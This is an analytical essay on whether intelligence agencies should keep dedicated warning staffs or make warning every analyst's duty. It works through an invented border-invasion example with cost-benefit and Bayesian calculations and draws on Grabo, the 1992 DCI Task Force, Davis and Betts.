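# Dedicated Warning Staffs or Warning as Every Analyst's Duty

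## What warning is and the ways to organize it

Governments keep intelligence services largely so that events abroad do not take them by surprise. Collectors gather information, analysts work out what it means, and leaders use the analysts' reports to decide what to do. Part of this work is warning, which means telling a decision-maker, in time to act, that a harmful event may be coming, such as an invasion, a coup, a terrorist attack or the collapse of a friendly government. In the United States, warning became a subject of its own after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and officials have argued since the early Cold War about who should do it. Some want a warning staff, a separate office or team whose main job is to look for threats and warn of them. Others would leave warning to the analysts who already follow each country or subject, and a third group wants some of both.

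People use the word "warning" in several ways, which is part of the trouble. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor 2024), a study from National Intelligence University, the US intelligence agencies' degree-granting school, separates warning as a mission (finding threats, tracking them and telling leaders about them), as a communication (the message itself) and as a mindset (a way of thinking about threats). Proctor thinks almost any good analyst would recognize the mission as their own job, which favours the view that everybody warns. He places whatever is special about warning in the mindset, and he is much less sure that everybody has that.

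### An invasion at ten percent

An invented case shows the difference between warning and ordinary analysis. An analyst has followed one country for eight years. Its army has just moved four divisions to a neighbour's border. It did this twice before, during quarrels over a river, and both times the troops went home. She puts the chance of an invasion in the next three months at 10 percent, so she honestly writes in her regular report that an invasion is unlikely. If her estimate is right, there will be no invasion in nine out of ten situations like this one.

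Now consider the leader who reads her report. Precautions (getting citizens out, sending the neighbour ammunition) would cost 1 unit, and they would avert 20 units of damage if the invasion came. Doing nothing costs on average 0.10 × 20 = 2 units. Preparing costs 1. So the leader should prepare, even though the invasion will probably not happen. More generally, precautions pay whenever

p × L > C,

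where p is the probability of the event, L the loss that the precautions would avert and C their cost. With these numbers the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. The word "unlikely" is no help in deciding, because it covers 10 percent and 2 percent alike, and at 2 percent the leader should save the money.

A warning analyst could look at the same border and agree exactly with the 10 percent, but would start from a different question. Most analysts try to find the most likely outcome, while the warning mindset is the habit of asking what could happen and how bad it would be. Proctor quotes a 1992 task force, set up for the Director of Central Intelligence (then the head of all the US intelligence agencies), which held that warning analysts find threatening developments because they look for them, and that other analysts mostly do not. Some Cold War practitioners applied this habit very broadly.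 In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article for fellow intelligence officers, Patton proposed that they treat every Soviet military exercise as a possible deployment or a rehearsal for attack. He conceded that anyone could fairly challenge such assumptions in a given case, and wanted officers to keep them in mind without being ruled by them.

It would help if the analyst printed the number and let the leader do the sum, but the leader still has to notice it. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026), a history of American reforms in the 1970s, describes officials arguing in 1975 that the daily bulletin might cover 15 or 20 situations, whereas a separate alert could fix a senior reader's attention on one. The year before, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had complained that after every crisis one could read the intelligence that had been available, but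 too often it had not reached him or the President. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the standard Cold War handbook on warning, held as an axiom that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has been warned, and *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) repeats this.

Writers disagree about how much more than that a warning must achieve. Many count it a success only if it persuades someone to act. Proctor requires only that it lead to a distinct decision, which may be a decision to do nothing. His standard seems fairer for judging an office, since a leader may have good reasons for accepting a 10 percent risk.

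### What happens to the ten percent

The woman in the example is a line analyst, which means she follows one country continuously and writes the regular reports on it. After some discussion, her office adopts her view as its analytic line, the settled judgment it repeats until someone formally changes it. Offices need such lines because a leader who got a new answer every morning would soon stop asking. But a line stated in words can stay the same through a lot of bad news. If a fifth division arrives and the analyst raises her estimate from 10 to 15 percent, "unlikely" still fits, and the next report can repeat the same sentence.

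Much of what an analyst writes is current intelligence, daily reporting on what has just happened. Readers want these reports, and agencies reward analysts for writing them. An event that has a steady 10 percent chance of happening within three months is hard to fit into daily reporting, because on most days there is nothing new to say about it.

Her report may also have to go through coordination, in which other offices must review and agree to it before it is issued. Patton describes an elaborate version, the weekly cycle of the Watch Committee, a panel of senior officers from the main US agencies. The committee's staff drew up an agenda on Monday, and each agency held a preparatory meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the members reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and drafted their conclusions in the meeting. Desk-level analysts commented on the full draft on Thursday, and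 the printed report went out on Friday.

Patton admitted that the procedure was ponderous but thought it worth having. Agencies that argued every week could agree quickly when they had to, and on occasion a conclusion reached the White House less than an hour after the committee was summoned. He also believed that joint review reduced the number of alarmist reports. Marchio quotes a later CIA background paper that called the committee's report bland and blamed the need for compromise wording to "paper over major differences" between the agencies. Such compromises could easily have turned the 10 percent into "cannot be excluded".

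Warning can fail through a miss, which is a harmful event nobody warned of, or a false alarm, which is a warning of an event that does not come. In ten situations like the invented one, an office that never warns will be right nine times and miss one invasion, for a loss of 20 units. An office that warns every time will raise nine false alarms, and if the leader prepares each time, the total loss will be 10 units. The second policy halves the loss, but anyone who follows it will look wrong most of the time.

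The sum holds only if the leader keeps listening. Proctor finds writers divided on whether false alarms erode that attention. Clark holds that people will normally forgive a false alarm far more easily than a miss. Others answer that repeated false alarms dull the reactions of analysts and leaders alike. If the leader in the example stops listening after the fifth alarm and the invasion comes on the eighth occasion, the country takes the full loss anyway. The total loss from a false alarm is therefore C plus some damage to the credibility of the next warning, and nobody has a good figure for that damage.

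Strategic warning is warning early enough for leaders to change policy or prepare. Most writers call notice of an attack about to begin tactical warning. The boundary has shifted since the Cold War, when strategic warning meant notice before the attack, preferably while the enemy was still preparing, and tactical warning covered the time between launch and impact. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, former intelligence officers whose book *Strategic Warning Intelligence* is the fullest recent treatment, put strategic warning at six months to two years ahead. Proctor would drop both terms, partly because an office can use a time limit to disown a threat that falls outside it.

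Whatever the labels, earlier warning leaves more time to act but rests on weaker evidence. The night before the hypothetical invasion, the evidence is excellent but the leader can do little with it. John Bird, a former head of warning for the US agencies, told an interviewer in 2017 that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment". Three months before the invasion, the leader can still try diplomacy, but the evidence is thin and he may dismiss it.

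### Six arrangements, three in dispute

Gentry and Gordon sorted the ways in which states have organized warning into six types, which Proctor lists. Applied to the four divisions on the border, they come out roughly like this:

1. National leaders as their own warning analysts. The leader reads the incoming reports on the divisions and decides for himself what they mean.
2. All analysts as warning analysts. No separate office exists. The line analyst has to see for herself that a 10 percent chance deserves a warning, and she has to send it.
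3. Separate organizations responsible for warning. An office with no regular country reports to write goes over the same evidence and sends its own message.
4. Hybrid organizations. A small warning staff asks the analyst what would change her mind, collects warnings from her and her colleagues, or challenges the line, while the line analysts do most of the writing.
5. Whole-of-government systems. Departments outside the intelligence services take part in the warning as well.
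6. No warning organization, by which Gentry and Gordon mean no effective intelligence system. Quite possibly nobody has counted the divisions.

(A review of the book by a serving intelligence officer, Manosevitz, in *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, counts five models, presumably because the last is the lack of one.)

The dispute is about three of these: making every analyst a warning analyst, keeping a separate warning staff, and using a hybrid of the two. Of the others, nobody recommends having no effective intelligence. A leader who acts as his own analyst still depends on someone to choose what reaches him. A whole-of-government system involves more people, but each department must still choose between assigning warning to a few people and expecting it of everyone.

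To get officers to think about warning at all times, Patton wrote, an agency could wage a "relentless educational campaign" among its whole staff or build up a small group of specialists who would look at information only from the warning point of view. He compared the campaign to one for highway safety, or against sin, and worried that if it did succeed, it might make everyone's reporting alarmist. He preferred the specialists, who he thought would not need deep knowledge of any region because they could rely on the experts for that. Decades later, Gentry and Gordon also argued against relying on line analysts, whom they considered unsuited to warning.

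The argument centres on several American offices. According to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, the Army asked in January 1950 for a second look at a State Department proposal for a Watch Committee, and such a committee was working by the end of the year. It later had a permanent staff, the National Indications Center. The Strategic Warning Staff replaced both on 3 March 1975, according to CIA's *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975) and Marchio. The government created the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, the senior official responsible for warning across all the agencies, in the late 1970s and abolished it in 2011, though the Defense Department has kept its own warning network.

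These bodies do not fit the typology neatly. The National Indications Center had 25 people, and most agencies relied on their normal internal processes to identify and evaluate the information they passed to it. The Strategic Warning Staff was smaller. The CIA memo provides for ten analysts, two each from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, and one each from the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the State Department. They were to ask the rest of the agencies for contributions but could publish their own interpretation, noting any major disagreement. The memo presents this as a way to avoid the "least common denominator" reports of the past. The mission is that of a separate staff, though the way of working looks mixed.

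Gentry and Gordon, the best-known critics of leaving warning to every analyst, are also hard to classify. Manosevitz reports that they want a small unit of senior analysts who are allowed to bypass normal coordination, while Proctor reads them as favouring a hybrid. Both readings can be right. For any proposed office, it is more useful to ask who would write most of the warnings and whether the staff could send one that the line analysts reject. In the invented case, if the analyst's own office would rather leave it at "unlikely", the leader hears about the 10 percent only if the staff can send a warning without that office's agreement.

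The camps disagree on four points. The first is whether long experience helps an analyst notice a threat. Eight years of covering one country may help her see that this time is different, or may teach her to expect that the troops will go home as they always have. The second is who feels responsible for warning, since line analysts may leave it to a dedicated staff where one exists, and just as easily to one another where none does. The third is whether leaders listen more to an expert they already know or to a separate warner whose whole job is to bring bad news. The fourth is whether a separate office can last, given that the United States has so often replaced or closed its own.

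## The case for a dedicated warning staff

Advocates of a separate warning staff usually argue that an ordinary office can lose sight of a threat with a 10 percent chance of happening, even when its analysts are careful. Daily reporting crowds the threat out, an office that has published "unlikely" is reluctant to retract it, and other offices tend to strike the alarming reading from the draft. Advocates conclude that someone must be assigned to look for threats and be free to report them when colleagues disagree.

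Cynthia Grabo drew on long experience in arguing for a dedicated warning staff. She joined Army intelligence soon after Pearl Harbor, specialized in strategic warning from 1949, and worked as a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee for all 25 years that it existed. She wrote her handbook in the early 1970s as a classified textbook, and a shortened, unclassified edition came out in 2002.

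### Keeping last month's reports

In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) argued against leaving warning to whoever is reading today's cables. Countries prepare for war over months, and an item that looked doubtful or even ridiculous when it arrived can make sense later, if somebody kept it and remembers it. The analyst who writes the daily reports seldom has time to keep track of such items. In a crisis, more cables come in and her superiors want more briefings and estimates, so she can hardly go back to what she read last month. The night duty officer may be the most up-to-date person in the building but never have seen the earlier items.

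Warning analysts drew up lists of indicators, which are steps an enemy would or might take before attacking. They then searched old and new reports for indications, which are evidence that the enemy was taking one of those steps. In her 1987 pamphlet *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo listed typical questions, such as whether the enemy is mobilizing, whether units have left their home stations for forward positions, and whether the army is requisitioning transport. She also recommended chronologies that set military and political events side by side, so that an analyst could try to work out when the enemy's leaders had made each decision.

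In the example of the four divisions on the border, suppose that an agent reported in March that the army had dropped its summer training programme, and that a railway specialist noticed in April that freight wagons were disappearing from civilian lines. Neither item was important enough for a daily report, and the analyst who follows the country may have forgotten one and never seen the other. Together with the divisions, they make it harder to believe that the troops are there for another dispute about a river.

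Daily reports can also mislead when there is nothing to put in them. Grabo observed that new indications may dry up ten days or two weeks before an attack. Readers of a bulletin with no fresh news from the border then get the impression that the danger is passing, and the analyst who writes it may come to believe so herself. Even on busy days she leaves out a good deal, because an item is too flimsy or too old, makes a dull story, or is too secret for the publication. For a week in October 1962 the agencies could not mention the Soviet missiles in Cuba in any of their usual reports. (President Kennedy knew about them, of course, so this was not a failure to warn, but anyone who relied on those reports would have missed the biggest crisis of the Cold War.)

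Grabo therefore wanted some analysts to do nothing except examine indications in depth. This part of the case is hard to dispute, since it rests mostly on the number of hours in a day, but it does not settle who should do this work. A country office could take one of its own analysts off daily reporting, and she would bring her eight years of knowledge with her. However, the office might put her back on daily reporting the next time it was short of people. In her 1987 pamphlet, Grabo also called it an error to leave warning to a few specialists, because a collector or an expert on some obscure technical subject may be the first to notice that something is wrong.

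### "Unlikely" in print and in committee

Analysts who have put a view in print are very reluctant to change it. Grabo called this "pride of previous position". People accept news that fits what they already think, and Grabo believed it took a large amount of unambiguous evidence to make them even consider an alternative. The line analyst in the example has seen the troops go home twice, so she has a sensible explanation ready when a fifth division arrives.

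Randolph Pherson described the difference between the two jobs in a 2021 talk, *The Tradecraft of Warning*. Line analysts build a model of how a country works, adjust it as news comes in, and often ignore items that don't fit, while warning analysts look for those items. Pherson had once run a unit that watched 26 countries for political instability, and he recalled that it never missed a call. His agency abolished it anyway, because the people it served saw no need for a separate warning department. His recollection is the only evidence for the unit's record, and the published summary of his talk gives no count of false alarms, so we can't tell whether the unit avoided misses simply by warning too often.

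Proctor, who is sceptical about much of the case for specialists, accepts that analysts find it harder to challenge an analytic line once they have formed it. By itself, this shows only that a second person should look at the evidence, and that person could be a colleague in the same branch. But if the branch chief has already defended "unlikely" to the leader's staff, a colleague who works for the same chief may have trouble getting that judgement changed.

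Then the draft goes to other offices. Grabo welcomed outside experts on points of fact, such as how much a railway can carry, but she objected to the search for a conclusion that everybody could sign. In her experience, the consensus of all the contributors and their supervisors was no more likely to be right than the judgment of a few analysts who knew the current evidence and had worked on earlier warning problems, and adding people often weakened the result. An agency can record its dissent in a footnote, but she found that the people who got a crisis right were usually a minority inside every agency, so no agency recorded their view as its dissent.

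A more recent writer in War on the Rocks complains that coordination gradually replaces candid analysis with generic assessments that will offend nobody. The writer quotes John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, as saying that published reports sometimes bear little resemblance to their first drafts. Critics of coordination ought to remember that Gentry also concedes the published reports are usually better than the drafts.

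Inquiries can make a minority of analysts look more reliable than it is. Officials hold inquiries into crises that ended in an attack, and among dozens of analysts somebody will nearly always have expected it. If one analyst predicts war in all ten of the border crises in the example, the inquiry into the one real invasion will find that she was right, and nobody will hold an inquiry into the other nine. Still, a minority that is right one time in ten is worth hearing when precautions cost 1 unit and avert a loss of 20. Grabo applied the same reasoning to Pearl Harbor. She thought the United States would probably have dispersed the fleet if intelligence officers had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 percent chance of a Japanese attack there.

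Coordination among agencies does not always blunt a warning. In October 1990, the US intelligence agencies used a National Intelligence Estimate, which all of them review, to warn that Yugoslavia was on the brink of collapse. According to Manosevitz, *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, by Gentry and Gordon, uses this as one of its four historical cases, a correct warning that senior policymakers ignored because they did not welcome it.

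### The 1992 task force

After the Cold War, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), Robert Gates, asked a five-member task force whether the American warning structure still made sense. The structure's first priority had been to warn of an attack by the Warsaw Pact, but Gates expected future threats to come from instability around the world. The DCI Task Force's report, *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), supports much of what Grabo had argued. The task force drew on 47 expert witnesses, who between them had produced or used warning intelligence for more than four decades.

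The panel, along with many senior managers it considered credible, believed that every major warning failure of the previous fifty years came from an inability to pull scattered raw intelligence together and draw a warning from it, rather than from a simple lack of information. If so, more satellites would not have helped much, and reform should start with the analysts.

The word "every" makes this a strong finding, and the declassified text lists no cases to support it, so it is best taken as the considered opinion of experienced people. Grabo agreed about the general pattern but allowed that poor or slow collection had caused some failures. She also gave an example of how hard it is to separate failures of collection from failures of judgment. Before Pearl Harbor, the United States had reconnaissance forces that could have searched for the Japanese fleet, but commanders lacked the information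 because they did not take the threat seriously enough to make full use of those forces.

A failure of analysis might equally call for better training of line analysts, and the DCI Task Force wanted that too. But it had a further reason to favour dedicated warning elements. It asked whether warning analysts use a different technique from other analysts, because that might justify a different structure, and found that they do not. Both apply the same logic to the same sources and draw on the same sort of experience, but warning analysts deliberately look for threats. Witnesses repeatedly told the panel that nearly everything about life in a large agency pushed analysts away from doing so. Analysts judged foreign leaders by the standards of their own culture, and their agencies prized consensus, which discouraged anyone from considering an "unthinkable" reading of ambiguous evidence.

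This explains why warning analysts would spot more threats, but the panel did not count how many each kind of analyst spotted. Its closest evidence was the opinion of customers. Staff of the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the congressional oversight committees repeatedly praised the National Intelligence Officer for Warning and his staff as insightful and generally ahead of emerging threats. The officer had warned before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, which may have helped his reputation.

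The panel was scathing about the national warning system around that officer and concluded that it was "more of an illusion than a reality". The governing directive spread responsibility so widely that nobody below the Director was really accountable. The agencies had treated the officer's post as a substitute for a warning programme when it should have been the centre of one. Their watch centres mostly reported current events, and few offices did organized work on long-term threats. One senior manager called warning important but underfunded and "surprisingly under-defined".

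Its main remedy was a single accountable official. The National Intelligence Officer for Warning would become a vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body that produces the agencies' joint estimates, and would be the Director's principal adviser on warning. The officers for each region would write or direct the warning assessments, or at least contribute their views. But if the vice chairman judged the joint assessment incomplete or misleading, he or she could add a separate one. In the invented case, the leader might learn of the 10 percent this way after the agencies had agreed on "unlikely".

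The DCI Task Force also wanted each major agency to set up or designate a small warning element, staffed by experienced analysts with demonstrated skills and direct access to senior managers. These analysts would investigate possible threats themselves and tell the line units what leaders needed warning about. They would also make sure collectors covered every reasonably possible outcome and pass alternative assessments to their counterparts in other agencies.

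The panel's other recommendations were more administrative. It asked for meetings at least once a month, each followed by a specific warning document, and for a stronger support staff in the same offices as the vice chairman. It wanted warning to cover the full range of national interests, including economic ones, and asked the Director to endorse the plan and revise his directive to match. Its members wrote that every earlier bureaucratic solution had failed in the long run and that reorganization alone could bring only marginal improvement. Their last page discusses whether the agencies would have enough money to support the new system.

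The plan did not relieve line analysts of warning duties. The panel assumed that warning is more comprehensive when line units and dedicated elements both provide it. Gates replied with a decision memorandum in July 1992. Supporters of a separate staff can fairly cite the report to argue that somebody should have warning as a main job, but it offers much less support for the stronger claim that line analysts cannot do it.

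### A unit outside the normal rules

Gentry and Gordon make the stronger claim, and according to Manosevitz, they also doubt that managers would support warning by line analysts. They believe American warning has decayed since the agencies eliminated the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, overemphasized current reporting and let specialized training decline.

The proposal for a small senior unit, exempt from normal coordination, follows from this diagnosis. Analysts with no daily reports to write have time to review old evidence, and those who have never published a judgment on the country have no earlier position to defend. Seniority presumably helps because people late in their careers have less to fear from a false alarm and know how to get a leader's attention. The exemption stops other offices from changing an estimate of 10 percent to "cannot be excluded".

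Gregory Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council until 2017, wrote in an endorsement for Gentry and Gordon's book that when every analyst is a warning analyst, "nobody is a warning analyst". He offered no evidence there, though as chairman he had been able to observe the arrangement. His remedy was milder than theirs. He wanted focal points for warning that would act as "goad and cheerleader" to the other analysts and try out new methods, which sounds closer to a mixed arrangement than to an exempt unit.

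### Whether warning takes a special temperament

Grabo thought good warning analysts were unusual people. Proctor lists the traits she looked for, including motivation, a capacity for hard work, initiative, a willingness to risk being wrong, and indifference to rewards and appreciation. In her 1987 pamphlet she added that some people are better than others at setting aside their preconceptions, whatever their expertise. She suspected that rigorous academic training could get in the way, because people trained to do careful research find it hard to reach a conclusion from evidence that is almost certainly inadequate. Gentry and Gordon agree, and maintain that virtually all specialists in warning and deception think few people are good at it, and that most American agencies reject this idea.

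Proctor objects that none of these writers has shown how the ideal warning analyst differs from any good analyst. He seems to be right about most of the qualities they list. Every office wants people who work hard and show initiative, and specialists are poor judges of whether their own field requires rare talent.

The best reply is that the last two traits, being able to bear looking wrong and not much minding who gets promoted, are more useful in a warning job than in most others, even if plenty of line analysts have them. An analyst who warns of events with a 10 percent chance of happening will usually look wrong, and one who calls them "unlikely" may well be promoted for being right, though both could be doing their jobs perfectly. An agency could test this by moving the same analysts between warning and line jobs and comparing their records, but neither side cites such a test.

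Supporters could also drop the claim about temperament without weakening their case much. The DCI Task Force attributed the difference to warning analysts' goals, which require no special personality. Proctor himself ends up close to that position. He doubts that most analysts can switch between their usual mindset and the warning mindset as needed. He thinks dedicated teams would probably be better than ordinary branches at considering unlikely possibilities, though he expects them to have their own organizational problems. He cites the psychologist Carol Dweck's research on fixed and growth mindsets as evidence that people might learn to make the switch. That research is about people's beliefs in their own capacity to improve, which is quite different from getting an analyst to argue against her own published line.

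If skill at warning is rare and inborn, an agency should find the few people who have it and keep them together for years. If ordinary analysts can develop it by serving on a warning staff, they can rotate through and take some of it back to their old desks. If training alone can produce it, the case for a separate staff has to rest on the staff's time and independence.

### Errors of an exempt unit

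Manosevitz complains that Gentry and Gordon do not address the pitfalls of their own unit, such as groupthink, confirmation bias and the selective use of evidence. This objection is serious because the exemption removes one of the checks that might catch such mistakes, and because people whose job is to find threats have a motive to find them.

A small sum shows what selective evidence can do. Start from the 10 percent and add two reports. The army has requisitioned civilian trucks, which has a 60 percent chance of happening if an invasion is coming and a 10 percent chance if it is not. The army has also not called up its reserves. The chance of that is 30 percent if an invasion is coming and 90 percent if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

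odds after = odds before × P(report, if invasion) / P(report, if no invasion).

The starting odds of an invasion are 1 to 9. The trucks multiply them by 6 and the missing reserve call-up divides them by 3, provided the two reports are independent. The result is 2 to 9, or about 18 percent. A warning staff that counted only the trucks would tell the leader 40 percent, while a line office that counted only the missing call-up would tell him a little under 4 percent, which is below the 5 percent at which precautions are worth taking.

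Line offices can also make the mistakes that Manosevitz describes. Pride of previous position is a form of confirmation bias, and a consensus among many agencies can also be groupthink. In this example, the line office's error does more harm because it leaves the leader unprepared. If precautions cost 5 units instead of 1, they would be worthwhile only above a probability of 25 percent, and the staff's error would do more harm.

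Grabo recommended Bayes' theorem, which requires analysts to rate each item separately for validity and relevance and so makes it harder to ignore the ones they dislike. She also rejected the idea that a warning staff should assume the worst. A staff that always did so, she wrote, would be crying wolf and would lose all credibility.

A warning staff can be exempt from coordination and still face criticism. The line office could read each warning before it went out and attach its own estimate and reasons, but could not hold it back. The vice chairman proposed by the DCI Task Force would have had a somewhat similar role, adding a personal assessment to the agencies' joint one. A leader who saw estimates of 40 percent and 4 percent on the same page could ask one side about the reserves and the other about the trucks.

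That would not correct a staff that was biased in the same direction year after year. Manosevitz himself offers a remedy elsewhere in his review. He faults Gentry and Gordon for dismissing the work of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and argues that nobody can improve the accuracy of analysis without systematically tracking predictions. A warning staff could keep such a record if it assigned a probability to every warning, although it would need to issue many warnings before the record meant much. If the events it rated at 10 percent happened about one time in ten, its false alarms would not count against it, but if they happened one time in fifty, Manosevitz's suspicion would look justified.

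## The case for making warning every analyst's duty

A warning staff usually has to learn about each country from the line analyst whose reports it second-guesses. People who want every analyst to warn would rather give that analyst the job of warning. In the example of the four divisions on the border, she has followed the country for eight years, reads its language, knows which sources exaggerate, and sees raw reports from the border as they arrive. A staff that watches the whole world will often see those reports later, or see only her summary of them.

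### What the country expert knows

Her experience changes how much a report is worth as evidence. The earlier calculation assumed a 10 percent chance that the army would requisition civilian trucks when no invasion was coming, so the trucks alone raised the probability of an invasion from 10 to 40 percent. But if she knows that the army borrows trucks in about half of all autumns to help with the harvest, the chance of seeing them without an invasion is 50 percent. The report then multiplies the odds of an invasion by 60/50, or 1.2, and raises the probability only to about 12 percent. A leader who believed the warning staff's 40 percent would spend 5 units on precautions to avert an expected loss of about 2.4.

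Her knowledge can also make her more alarmed than an outsider. Suppose a field hospital arrives at the border. An outsider might put the chance of that at 80 percent before an invasion and 40 percent otherwise, assuming that hospitals often travel with large deployments. The hospital's arrival would then double the odds of invasion, raising the probability from 10 to 18 percent. But in eight years of watching this army's exercises, she has hardly ever seen it bring a hospital. She agrees with the 80 percent but puts the chance without an invasion at 4 percent, so she multiplies the odds by 20 and gets a 69 percent probability of invasion.

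Supporters of a warning staff can answer that the staff could telephone her. Patton expected his specialists to rely on regional experts in this way. It works if the staff knows what to ask, but nobody rings up about the harvest unless they already suspect that the trucks have an innocent explanation. It also takes up her time, which is what the staff was supposed to save. (The same eight years may have taught her that the troops always go home. That objection needs evidence, and invented numbers can't settle it.)

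People in leaders' offices know her too. If the warning staff sends a message that contradicts her reports, the leader will probably ask for the person who covers the country, and she will tell him that an invasion is unlikely. The warning staff then has to overcome her reputation as well as the leader's reluctance to act. Proctor observes that people may distrust a warning that comes from outside their circle or uses unfamiliar terms. But he also thinks the officers who brief a leader in person usually understand him better than line analysts or warning analysts, so the expert's advantage with leaders may be smaller than it looks.

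Finally, a separate staff gives everyone else an excuse to leave warning to it. An analyst who notices something odd may assume that the warning staff is already dealing with it. Experiments on shared responsibility can help test whether this happens. The DCI Task Force complained that agencies used the national warning officer as a substitute for a warning programme, which suggests a similar problem.

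### The case in its defenders' words

Few people have argued at length in print that all warning should belong to line analysts. The idea has mainly been CIA doctrine. In a preface to a 2003 paper, the director of the Sherman Kent Center, a CIA body that studied methods of analysis, wrote that the agency's analytic directorate had long held that "every analyst is a warning analyst". The director added that "sound analytic tradecraft is the best assurance of good warning analysis". If that is right, an agency that wants better warning should improve its ordinary analysis, and a separate profession of warners would add little.

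In *On Warning*, a 1965 article for other intelligence officers, Keith Clark wrote that "art, old-fashioned expertise, and a judicious amount of imagination" still counted for more than science in forecasting political events. He did not discuss whether a separate office should do the warning, so neither side can cite him in support. He wrote mainly about which warnings to give. He thought an office that warned of everything could never be blamed for silence but would lose most of its readers and leave the rest hysterical or apathetic, and he preferred an occasional miss. He wanted analysts to choose their warnings by how likely an event was, how much it mattered to the government, and how soon it might come.

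Supporters of line analysts can argue that judging likelihood takes local knowledge. Clark pointed out that a coup plot's enemies are most likely to stop it if it leaks, so many of the plots an intelligence service hears about never lead to a coup. Someone who collects reports of plots from all over the world will accumulate many of these. An analyst who knows the plotters and which colonels actually command troops has a better chance of picking out the serious one.

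Mark Lowenthal, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, supports the case less directly. Gilmour cites a 2015 work of his for the point that the key word in strategic warning is "strategic", which concerns what deserves a warning and doesn't settle who should give it. Proctor quotes Lowenthal as writing that in cyberspace "the issue of capabilities has basically disappeared". Traditional indicator lists depend on visible preparations, such as trucks and divisions. If there is nothing comparable to count before a cyber attack, general warning analysts can't use one of their favourite tools, and technical knowledge of the subject becomes more valuable.

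The fullest defence comes from Jack Davis, who had worked for the CIA since 1956, first as an employee and then as a contractor. In *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, Davis (2002) reviewed official criticisms of the agency's warning record. He concluded that challenging assumptions and detecting deception were daily duties for all the agency's analysts, "not just for methodologists and specialists". He wanted analysts to learn the skills for both before they took on difficult subjects.

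Four months later, Davis (2003) took a clearer position on organization in *Strategic Warning*, recommending that the units which write the regular reports also do most of an expanded warning effort. Analysts there could draw on their colleagues' knowledge, databases and contacts with policymakers. He wanted more analysts with better warning skills, without a more complicated organization chart.

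But Davis was not satisfied with the doctrine as it stood. On whether every analyst was really a warning officer, he wrote, "Probably so, if intent rather than effect is the standard." He also recognized that a line analyst who warns will often seem to be discrediting her own colleagues. For that reason he kept an important role for specialized bodies, including the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. They would write independent warnings and give line analysts a temporary base away from the pressures of their home offices. The officer would also advise on methods and help warnings reach senior officials. This is closer to a mixed arrangement than to the slogan that every analyst is a warning officer, and Davis did not go as far as arguing that the separate staff should be abolished.

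Davis cared so much about contacts with policymakers because of how he interpreted the attacks of 11 September 2001. Judging from the public record, he thought the agencies had warned that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and that officials had received and believed the warning but had not taken protective measures on the scale required. Davis suspected that they might have committed themselves more fully if the judgment had been their own. So he proposed that policymakers help to choose the subjects for warning, select the indicators and watch them. That is easier for analysts who deal with those policymakers every week than for a staff that works apart. But officials who help to choose the subjects may also steer the analysts' conclusions, and Davis cited Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s as reminders of that danger.

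### Testing the line from inside

All this assumes that analysts will question judgments they have published many times. Davis's 2002 paper describes how the CIA tried to get them to do so. In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war soon, because they assumed it would need several years to recover from its long war with Iran. So many of them shared this assumption that they rarely examined it or noticed how much their conclusion depended on it.

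Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1995, responded with a method that became known as linchpin analysis. The analyst names the assumptions her conclusion depends on and states how strong the evidence is for each. She then lists triggers, which are events that could invalidate an assumption, and signposts, which are early signs that the conclusion needs revising.

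In the invented border example, the analyst's judgment of "unlikely" rests largely on the assumption that the army came because of the quarrel over the river. Settling that quarrel would be a trigger, and the arrival of a field hospital would be a signpost. If she lists both in her report and the two governments settle the quarrel on Tuesday, the leader can ask on Wednesday why the troops are still there. Her own report lets him question her judgment without a second office having to get its own warning to him.

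The method works only if analysts use it. Davis wrote in 2002 that testing key assumptions had become the agency's standard and part of the course for new analysts. Yet in May 1998 India resumed nuclear testing, as its new government had promised during the election campaign, and critics faulted the agencies for not anticipating it. Separate reviews by Admiral David Jeremiah and the CIA's inspector general found that analysts and managers still did too little to test their assumptions. The inspector general pointed to pressure for speed, brevity and decisive judgments.

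Kuwait is an awkward example for this side, since the national warning officer did warn of that invasion. Part of Jeremiah's remedy was for the agencies to bring in outside experts, both on the subject and on methods of analysis, whenever an event such as a change of government made the old assumptions doubtful. This implies that line analysts sometimes need a challenge from outside, though it doesn't require a permanent office to supply one.

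This record is a weak basis for dismissing line analysts. Davis noted that neither the directorate nor its critics kept a scorecard of successful warnings, so the lessons came mostly from failures. He did cite some successes, such as the warnings that helped the United States defuse preparations for war between India and Pakistan in the early 1990s, but a few inquiries and remembered successes are not enough to calculate a success rate.

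### Betts and the permanent dissenter

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, gave this camp its best theoretical argument in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable. Proctor calls Betts's studies the most often cited on the subject. Betts argued that evidence before a crisis is ambiguous and that leaders interpret it through their own beliefs and under time pressure. In his view, reorganization removes none of these problems, and a procedure that fixes one weakness tends to create or worsen another.

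Betts considered the usual remedies. A government could assume the worst whenever the evidence is unclear, but the constant precautions would be expensive, might provoke the enemy, and would lose credibility as they became routine. It could expose leaders to more competing views, but a leader faced with several respectable opinions may choose the one he already held. Or it could appoint a devil's advocate, a person or unit whose job is to argue against the prevailing judgment. Betts expected this to become a ritual, because everyone would know that the advocate was disagreeing out of duty.

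A simple calculation supports his argument. If a unit objects every time analysts call an invasion "unlikely", it is 100 percent likely to object whether or not an invasion is coming. Its objection therefore multiplies the odds of invasion by 1, and a leader who starts at 10 percent stays there. A line analyst's warnings can be more informative, partly because they are rare. Suppose she warns before half of all invasions and in only 5 percent of the cases where no invasion follows. Her warning multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the leader's estimate from 10 percent to about 53 percent.

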